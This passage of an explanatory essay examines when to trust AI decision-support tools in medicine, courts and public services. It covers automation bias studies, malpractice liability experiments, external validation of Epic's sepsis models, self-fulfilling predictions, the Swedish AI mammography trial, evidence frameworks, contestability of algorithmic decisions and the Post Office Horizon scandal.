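Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested such sets on members of the public in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, using tasks like naming the object in a photograph. The trial was randomised and preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plan beforehand. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage, probably because a conformal set varies in size, and its size shows the user which cases are hard.

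The same researchers later found that prediction sets could widen the gap in accuracy between groups, and that making coverage equal across groups widened it further. A group whose cases are hard for the model needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, and a long list of possibilities helps people less. Setting a separate cut-off for each group, as the section on measurement suggested, therefore makes the statistical guarantee fairer but can make the final decisions less fair. A hospital would have to measure decisions as well as coverage to know whether this had happened.

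### Automation bias and time pressure

Even experts can fail to use their own knowledge. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight, either by following a wrong suggestion or by overlooking a problem the machine didn't flag.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

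Training in AI doesn't fully protect doctors from being misled by wrong advice either. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the doctors who received error-free advice.

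There is limited evidence that time pressure makes people more likely to accept wrong AI advice, even though it leaves them less time to check it. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on frequency.

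People may not notice the bias in themselves. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists. Only four agreed that they looked less carefully at a scan after the software had marked it negative, while twenty said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. These are self-reports, and the mammogram experiment suggests that actual behaviour could be rather different.

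We can't tell from this evidence how much displaying uncertainty would reduce automation bias among busy clinicians. The effect may be limited, since readers in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues often ignored a link even though they were under no time pressure. A tired doctor is more likely to notice a single number beside the verdict than a chart that takes a click to open.

### Liability for overriding AI

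Doctors may also follow a system they don't trust, because they fear being sued if they reject its advice and turn out to be wrong.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, describes mock-jury experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. In the main study, published in NEJM AI in June 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public judged invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a sign of lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had spotted the abnormality, and whether jurors learned how often the AI made mistakes.

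Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. The figure was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had overruled the AI. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI.

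Jurors judged radiologists less harshly when they knew the AI's error rate. Among jurors told that the AI had also missed the bleed, a third sided with the patient if they learned its false omission rate (the share of its all-clear results that are wrong), compared with half if they didn't. Bernstein attributes this to a tendency to think of AI as infallible until told otherwise. Another possibility is that a bleed seems especially hard to see if it was missed by software that seldom misses one. Jurors were also less likely to blame a radiologist who had overruled the AI if they knew its error rate.

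So uncertainty information influenced the people judging the doctor, but the study didn't test how it affects doctors who see it. A doctor who dismissed an alarm would presumably be easier to defend if the display had recorded that only one in ten such alarms is real, and harder to defend if it had recorded a 90% chance of a bleed.

Doctors may still have an incentive to follow an alarm even when the system shows its uncertainty accurately. Suppose 2% of the alarms a doctor feels able to dismiss turn out to be real. A doctor who dismisses 100 of them will miss two bleeds on average, and either could lead to a lawsuit. Ordering 100 extra scans carries little legal risk for the doctor, and although about 98 will be unnecessary, most of the burden falls on the patients and whoever pays for their care. Bernstein worries about this kind of "defensive medicine", and *Understanding the Impact of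 Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) notes that doctors already order tests and refer patients to specialists partly as legal protection. In the survey of 65 radiologists, about a third worried about their legal position when they overrode the software.

The law does not necessarily reward doctors for following whatever a system displays. Legal scholars had feared that doctors would reject good but unusual advice from AI because courts favour standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* tested this idea on American adults in March 2020. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical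 experts, whereas American courts leave the question to a jury.

Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The Americans gave these average ratings:

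| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points whether or not the AI agreed. A doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose got neither increase. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, either choice earned only one increase, so accepting and rejecting the advice were rated nearly equally.

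The German doctors also judged it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it (5.31 versus 6.03). Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the doctors also saw little difference between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice. This finding is less certain than the American one because the sample was so small that the data are compatible with a difference of about 0.7 points, as large as the one for standard advice.

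Mock trials of this kind leave out much of a real trial. Participants read a short summary and knew that the patient had been harmed, but they did not hear rival experts or deliberate with one another as real jurors do. According to Bettelheim, there are also few legal precedents on AI and malpractice in fields like radiology, so nobody knows how closely actual verdicts will follow these results. But doctors who expect to lose in court can change their behaviour even if that expectation is wrong.

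In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Shielding clinicians would reduce the pressure on them to agree with the software, but without the requirements for companies, it could leave injured patients with nobody to sue.

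Changing how doctors work with the software might also reduce their legal risk. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first alone and then again with the AI's result. The experiment can't separate the effect of the second reading from that of the independent first opinion.

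Having radiologists record an opinion before they see the AI's result could also limit automation bias, and it would let a hospital count how often they change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing it. But this takes more of their time, and hospitals often buy the software to save that time.

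## Checking predictions against outcomes after deployment

An error rate shown to a doctor or a jury is useful only if it holds for the people they are deciding about. External validation checks this by testing a model on people or places not used to build it, preferably with an independent team running the test. Even a precise claim may not be tested fairly, because decisions based on the software can change which outcomes occur and which get recorded.

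### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

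AUROC measures how well the scores separate patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%) and caught the other 843. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, so only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, and staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model caught only 183 sepsis cases in which clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

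The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between the two AUROCs to the definitions of sepsis and its onset. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected that Epic had built the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, though he didn't think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

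A model developed this way is prone to leakage, which happens when the test includes information that would not be available in time for a useful prediction. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that measured this effect in 77,000 adults. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted its scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect a serious infection, so the model's scores seem to have reflected their suspicions.

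In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that each health system can tune to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The range was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, so leakage explains little of the model's success.

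Most of the new version's alarms are still false. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed in the next 12 hours. The software also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. They made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Despite the improvement, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

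### Drift

A good result at one hospital may not hold at another, or at the same hospital a year later. The second version caught 60% of cases with a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests in which the original model's AUROC also varied, from 0.47 to 0.83.

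Drift is a change over time in the patients, the data or the way the two relate to outcomes. In Britain, researchers tested Google's software for reading mammograms on 115,973 past images and then ran it at 12 working clinics. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the data from the clinics differed enough from the earlier data that the software's threshold had to change.

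A software update can also improve one measure of performance and leave another unchanged. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial product on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both versions gave their highest score to about 45% of the cancers found between screenings.

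### Selective labels

A court that uses a risk score to decide whom to release before trial learns which of the people it released commit new offences, but never what the people it detained would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and the police rearrest 140 of those released. If the court had released everyone, the rearrest rate could have been anything from 14%, if none of the other 300 had been rearrested, to 44%, if all of them had. A larger sample would not narrow this range.

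The cases with known outcomes can also be misleading. Suppose the software gives each of 100 defendants a 60% risk of rearrest, and the judge releases only the 20 who have an employer or relative to vouch for them. If the police rearrest six of the 20, or 30%, the software seems to have predicted twice the true risk. But the judge used information the software didn't have to pick the safest defendants, so the 60% figure may be right for the whole group.

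When courts assign cases to judges at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The outcomes of people whom only the lenient judges release therefore indicate what some of the strict judges' detainees would have done if released. This is only a partial solution because it provides no information about defendants whom every judge would detain.

The sepsis studies have a similar gap. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If the software and the staff both missed a case, the study counted it as a correct prediction of no sepsis.

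An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that help to label the patient as having sepsis, which makes the alert count as correct. In the 2026 study, the second version sent alerts while the original ran in the background, so this effect would have favoured the second version. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that it may have inflated the accuracy they measured. But they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

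### Self-fulfilling predictions

Suppose a model predicts an 80% risk of death for each of 100 patients. Their doctors decide that treatment is futile and withdraw it, and 80 of the patients die. The model would pass the calibration test described earlier, even if only 50 would have died with treatment and the other 30 died because the doctors acted on its predictions.

Suppose a model predicts 80% mortality for a group of patients, of whom 50 in 100 die with treatment and 80 in 100 die without it. If doctors had always treated such patients before the model was deployed, the old records would show 50 deaths per 100, and the prediction would have been wrong. If doctors then withhold treatment because of the prediction, mortality rises to 80% and the prediction becomes accurate. An audit that only covers outcomes from launch day onward would not detect the problem.

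A model that was accurate from the start can do similar harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital treats only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

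A hypothetical example shows why the usual checks miss this. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 70 survive for six months with or without treatment. In the fast-growing group, 50 survive that long with treatment and 30 without. When the hospital treated everyone, the model's AUROC was 0.60. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die and the AUROC rises to 0.70, because the gap between the two groups' survival rates has widened.

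In this case, a calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which only 30% now survive. But it would not show whether the change was good or bad. If a model gives 100 people a 40% risk of a heart attack, and their doctors respond by prescribing drugs that reduce the number of attacks from 40 to 25, the model is also badly calibrated afterwards, even though its predictions helped patients.

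Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its launch either changed no one's treatment or changed it without affecting outcomes. They also show that a fall in AUROC can be a sign of success, and suggest that this could change how the 2021 sepsis study is interpreted. Their proofs cover a deliberately simple case, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model sorts patients into two groups.

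A self-fulfilling prediction can also prevent doctors from noticing medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that denies ECMO, a form of life support, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the technology improves, the hospital will not find out that some of these patients could now live. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that a model learning from new data should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This would reduce the bias but leave the model with less data to learn from.

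### Proxy outcomes

Optum's algorithm used cost as a stand-in for illness, so it could have passed every test in this section so far if the testers had compared its predictions with costs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem in 2019 by comparing its scores with how ill the patients were.

Many other outcomes are also proxies. Rearrest is a proxy for reoffending, but it also depends on where the police patrol. Billing codes were the proxy for sepsis in Epic's first model, and the combination of a culture, antibiotics and signs of organ damage was the proxy in the 2026 study.

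The remedy is to measure the real outcome in a sample of cases, even if doing so for everyone is too expensive. A hospital could ask doctors to review the records of randomly chosen patients, including those the software never flagged and nobody treated. This takes a lot of work because sepsis occurred in only 3.3% of visits in the four health systems, so a random sample of 1,000 records would contain about 33 cases.

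### Silent running, randomised trials and monitoring

In silent running, the software scores real patients as they arrive, but nobody treating them sees the scores. Before any woman's care depended on Google's software, the British clinics tested it this way on 9,266 cases and found that it needed a new threshold. Because silent scores can't influence treatment, they can't become self-fulfilling. But doctors' decisions still determine which outcomes become known, and a silent test can't show whether doctors would make better decisions with the software. Silent running is also hard to arrange once a hospital relies on a system. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts.

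Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Researchers choose at random which caregivers can use the model, then compare the outcomes of all their patients. If 80 of every 100 high-risk patients died on wards with the model and 50 on wards without it, the harm would be obvious even if the model's predictions were accurate. A court could similarly choose at random which judges see a risk score, and compare both new offences and time in detention, without releasing anyone at random.

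Randomising whole wards keeps doctors from applying what they have learned from the software to patients in the comparison group. However, outcomes on the same ward are correlated, so the trial needs more patients. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.01, it needs 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 times as many as a trial that randomises individuals.

A staged field trial starts in a few places, with stopping rules agreed in advance. It is cheaper than a randomised trial and limits the damage if the software is bad. But if evaluators only compare outcomes before and after the launch, they can mistake the effects of a mild winter or a new ward manager for effects of the software.

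Monitoring has to continue after any trial, because a trial can't detect later drift, but developers often don't plan for it. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that only 9% of documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included a prospective study of the device after its release. Hospitals should track who receives treatment and what happens to them, since the radiotherapy example shows that monitoring accuracy alone is not enough. They could also keep a few randomly chosen wards without the software for comparison.

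### The Swedish mammography trial

Some of the strongest evidence for any AI decision support system comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

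The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't find and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. This choice largely solves the selective labels problem. A woman with a clear mammogram doesn't have a biopsy, so nobody can tell at the time whether the result was right, but doctors will diagnose many of the missed cancers over the next two years.

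The software was meant to save radiologists' time, so the researchers only needed to show that it was not much worse than standard screening. They decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
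| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its target of keeping the upper limit below 20%, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers (p = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an absolute difference of 0.21 per 1,000 women, or about one fewer interval cancer for every 4,800 women screened.

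Press coverage was less careful. The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as an established reduction. Its headline is based on counts that Gommers and colleagues report only descriptively, such as 43 aggressive interval cancers with AI and 59 without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance more than one time in ten.

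The increase in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or some of them might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help distinguish these possibilities.

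The case for AI is strongest on workload. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, and the full results show no sign that this led to more missed cancers or false alarms. The interim analysis also found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that *Augmentation or erosion?* notes was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

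The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and it collected no data on race or ethnicity. The software was the older of the two versions that researchers later compared in Norway.

### Matching evidence to stakes

Few developers could afford to follow 100,000 people for two years, and software that recommends films doesn't need such a trial. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025) proposes five levels of evidence:

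| Level | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's own tests, and success stories | Whether it works for real people in varied conditions |
| 2 | Simulations and tests on past cases | Long-term behaviour, side effects and how users adapt |
| 3 | Independent audit or peer review | How it behaves inside real institutions |
| 4 | Monitored field trial that can be reversed | Whether the results hold in other places and times |
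| 5 | Certification with continuing review | Left open for the review to find |

Product recommendations need only Level 1 or 2. Software that screens job applicants needs Level 3 and a monitored pilot. Decisions that are hard to reverse, such as those about welfare eligibility, need a Level 4 pilot followed by Level 5. By this standard, hospitals adopted the first Epic model far too early, because they were already relying on it when the independent test showed its weaknesses.

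The paper gives the example of an employer that wants to use AI to shortlist applicants. After an independent audit, the employer tries the software in two business units for six months. Managers and candidates can opt out. If the share of applicants selected from any group falls below an agreed level for two weeks in a row, the employer pauses the software for that type of job and investigates.

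The stopping rule is good, but the audit has a selective labels problem. It is meant to measure how often the software wrongly rejects good applicants from each group, but the employer can't see how rejected applicants would have performed unless it hires some of them anyway.

The ladder also ranks types of evidence without setting a standard for the quality of each study. A Level 4 trial doesn't need a comparison group, so the model that led to 30 needless deaths could pass one. Certification is at the top, although a certificate is only as reliable as the tests it is based on. But the ladder does include, at every level, the question of whose lives the evidence came from. This matters because pilots often take place in well-funded institutions, and poorer ones then adopt the software based on the results.

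Konrad and colleagues propose a checklist. Before an institution can use a system for a particular purpose, it must define the permitted uses, have a way to check outputs, monitor failures, name someone responsible, let affected people appeal, and set conditions for withdrawing the system. Each item scores 1 or 0, and the lowest score is the overall score, so excellent monitoring can't make up for the lack of an appeal process. Approval covers only that purpose because performance varies so much between tasks. In one experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one management problem correctly.

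A system could meet all six conditions and still predict badly, because the checklist records whether checks exist, not how the system performed on them. Konrad and colleagues intend a full score to mean only that an institution may consider using the system. The checklist would work better alongside the ladder than in place of it.

### Whether a track record is enough

A system may pass every one of these tests even though nobody can explain how it reaches its answers. According to computational reliabilism, a theory proposed by the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek in 2018, people can still be justified in believing the system's results if the process is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs. The user also needs reasons to think it reliable, which can come from validation, robustness tests, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

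Hospitals already judge surgeons this way, by exams, supervised practice and results, without a theory of what happens in a surgeon's brain. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) similarly argues that human minds are opaque too, so a rule against trusting any opaque process would forbid scientists from trusting one another. But he doesn't think reliability is enough. He also wants developers to monitor their systems and provide reasonably faithful explanations, which the language models discussed earlier often fail to provide.

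In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) accept much of the theory but argue that reliability is a property of the person and the software together. If a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while an engineer who knows the system's limits will look again. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another.

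They add that the required reliability should rise with the stakes. Most users can't judge reliability, so they need independent certifiers, who in turn need to know the main design choices and likely sources of error. One of their examples is a police robot that maps radiation, but currently only from solid objects. A perfect record in rooms with solid sources would therefore be no reason to trust its map in a laboratory with contaminated air.

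A track record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If a system has run n times without a failure, and the runs are independent and alike, the highest failure rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is about 3/n. A thousand safe runs rule out a rate above 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million safe runs, all in the same conditions and with the same version of the system.

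This limit matters for decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, whose worst failures might have no precedent. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, 2026) argue that whoever approves such a system must show that they understand the decision. They worry that companies are rushing these decisions, and that AI can now write a coherent safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that no human really understands.

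Under this method, the decision-maker signs a statement that they sufficiently understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why they face this choice rather than another. They must be able to explain each of these in their own words, predict how the safety argument would change if a piece of evidence weakened, and find plausible objections to the argument.

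The decision-maker can rely on other people's understanding but must write down why that is justified. This makes the chain of trust that Hardwig described visible. They also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must learn more, justify relying on someone who understands it, or not make the decision.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They found that looking for gaps in understanding led them to improve the safety argument and the system's design. But they didn't try out their tests of a decision-maker's understanding, so there is no evidence yet that people who pass make better decisions, and an articulate executive might pass without understanding much.

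A record of fair tests seems a better reason to trust a sepsis alert than an explanation of how it works, because outcomes arrive within days and cases number in the thousands. Doctors had a convincing explanation for why suppressing irregular heartbeats would save lives, but a trial proved them wrong. A hospital still needs to understand the alert well enough to know when its record applies. Its medical director doesn't need to know how the second Epic model combines its variables, but must know that it gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. A company deciding whether to release a frontier model may have no record of the failures that matter most, so it has to rely more on understanding the model.

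## Challenging an AI output as an affected person or in court

A system with an excellent record will still be wrong about some people, and an agency that checks only the system's average accuracy may never find out which ones. Those people often know that the system is wrong about them. For example, a man whose benefits stop because software marked his claim as probable fraud knows whether he lied on the form. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person or outsider to challenge an output and have it corrected.

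To challenge a decision to cut their benefits, a person first needs to be told that software played a part in it. They also need to know the grounds for the decision, such as the facts the agency held about them, the score and the threshold. Then they need a way to test those grounds, and someone with the power to restore their benefits. A letter listing every variable in the model is little use if they can only reach a call handler who can't change anything. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, argue that information about public-sector AI is meaningful only if people can relate it to their own lives and act on it.

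### Four levels of challenge

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contestability from recourse. Recourse means showing a rejected loan applicant what to change, such as paying off another debt, on the assumption that the decision was correct. An applicant who contests the decision believes that the bank was wrong and that she would have repaid the loan.

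The bank can't see the future, so it estimates her chance of repaying from recorded facts. Suppose it lends to anyone with a chance above 80%. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four things she might establish, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What she establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about her | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong by the bank's own standard | 90% of people with her details repay, but the model gave her 70% |
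| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for someone similar | The model wrongly rejects people who earn slightly more than she does |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimate is off for someone similar | The model gives a neighbour 60% instead of 65%, and rejection is right either way |

"Normative" here refers to the bank's own aims, whether or not they are good. Only the top two levels justify reversing her rejection, since nearly every model is wrong about some people.

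Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the common kinds of explanation of a model's behaviour reach only the lower two levels, even when she combines them with sound intuitions about lending. Many researchers had expected such explanations to help people in her position.

A counterfactual explanation gives a rejected loan applicant the closest case in which the decision would have been different. The bank might tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £30,100 instead of £30,000. She could reply that such similar people should get the same decision. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the decision to lend at £30,100. She could also be wrong, because any fixed threshold will separate some nearly identical people, even if the model is perfect.

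Another method, LIME, fits a simple linear approximation to the model around her case and shows whether each fact raises or lowers the estimate. If it shows that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, that is suspicious, and the model's estimates for cases like hers may be wrong. But this doesn't show that correcting them would lift her estimate above 80%.

"Anchors" are sets of facts that almost always produce the same decision among similar applicants. A rejected applicant might think her high salary should be enough for approval, while an anchor shows that the model rejects nearly everyone like her who recently changed jobs. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this conflict shows only that there is an error somewhere among similar cases, not necessarily in hers. This seems too pessimistic in one respect, because if her salary really were enough, her own rejection would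 be wrong. But she could seldom prove that her salary was enough, since large debts can outweigh a high salary.

Other evidence can reach the higher levels. For example, the bank may have listed debts in the applicant's record that belong to someone else with the same name. If the model approves the loan once she corrects the record, the bank can defend the rejection only by questioning its own model. To find such errors, she needs to see her data and try different values in the model.

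An affected person can also offer facts that the model did not use. If software flags a student for cheating, she might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering extra evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker weighs it perfectly. In practice, the software usually cannot weigh such evidence, so a teacher has to do it.

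### When equally accurate models disagree

Equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same person, as they did for the patients with ovarian tumours in Leuven. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Some of these differences come from arbitrary choices, such as a model's random starting point.

Suppose the bank could have built 100 equally well-supported models, of which 70 would reject the applicant and 30 would approve her. It picked one at random. If the correct decision is to approve her, it had a 70% chance of picking a model that gets her wrong. If the correct decision is to reject her, it had a 30% chance. Nobody knows which decision is correct, but the chance of picking a wrong model was at least 30% either way. In general, with accurate data about the person:

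P(a randomly chosen model is wrong about her) ≥ min(share approving, share rejecting)

This is a stronger challenge than a strange explanation because it concerns her own case. The models can disagree because their estimates are all close to the threshold, or because they are spread widely on both sides of it. Freiesleben and colleagues want institutions to tell people how much the models disagree about them, and they count such disagreement as one kind of evidence that warrants reversing a decision.

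However, the 30% describes the bank's method of choosing a model, not the probability that her rejection was wrong. The bank could reply that 70 of the 100 models support its decision. The disagreement therefore seems a better reason to decide her case again, with more evidence, than to approve the loan automatically.

Agreement among the models also proves little, because if all 100 reject her, the formula guarantees only that the chance of error is at least zero. A small sample will often miss disagreement too. If 5% of the possible models would approve her, a sample of ten will include none of them about 60% of the time.

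The result also depends on who chooses the models. In Leuven, varying only the random sample of training data would have hidden most of the disagreement, and a bank that wanted few successful challenges could vary only that. Freiesleben and colleagues would require the bank to choose models at random from all plausible, high-performing ones, without regard to the person's details, but someone independent would have to check that it did.

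These measures cost money and could expose commercial secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest a decision may be meaningless without them, and that an institution that cannot provide them should perhaps not automate the decision. In their reading, European data protection law arguably already gives people access to this evidence.

This approach works best when both sides want the correct answer. A bank gains by lending to someone who will repay, but an organisation whose reputation depends on its software may prefer not to find an error.

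### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The sub-postmasters who ran many of those branches had to cover the shortfalls it showed, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

In English law, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to prove that a computer was working properly before they relied on its records. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing this requirement. The commission argued that it was becoming harder to meet as computers grew more complex, and that it overlooked data entry mistakes, a major cause of error. Parliament repealed section 69 in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999.

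Courts then relied on an older presumption, which they had applied to devices such as traffic lights, that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence that the computer might have malfunctioned, and the prosecution would then have to prove that the computer was reliable.

Challenging the computer's output was close to impossible for sub-postmasters. Fujitsu held the records of known errors, and the defendants couldn't search them. The Post Office's helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having the same trouble. Without the records, a sub-postmaster could say only that the computer must be wrong, which sounded like an excuse.

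Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he represented himself because he couldn't afford a lawyer. In 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly. The court ordered Castleton to pay costs of about £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for Horizon data before her trial for theft in 2010. The judge refused to stop the case, the jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. A few days before the trial, the Post Office's legal department had received a note about a bug that affected dozens of branches, but the defence never saw the note.

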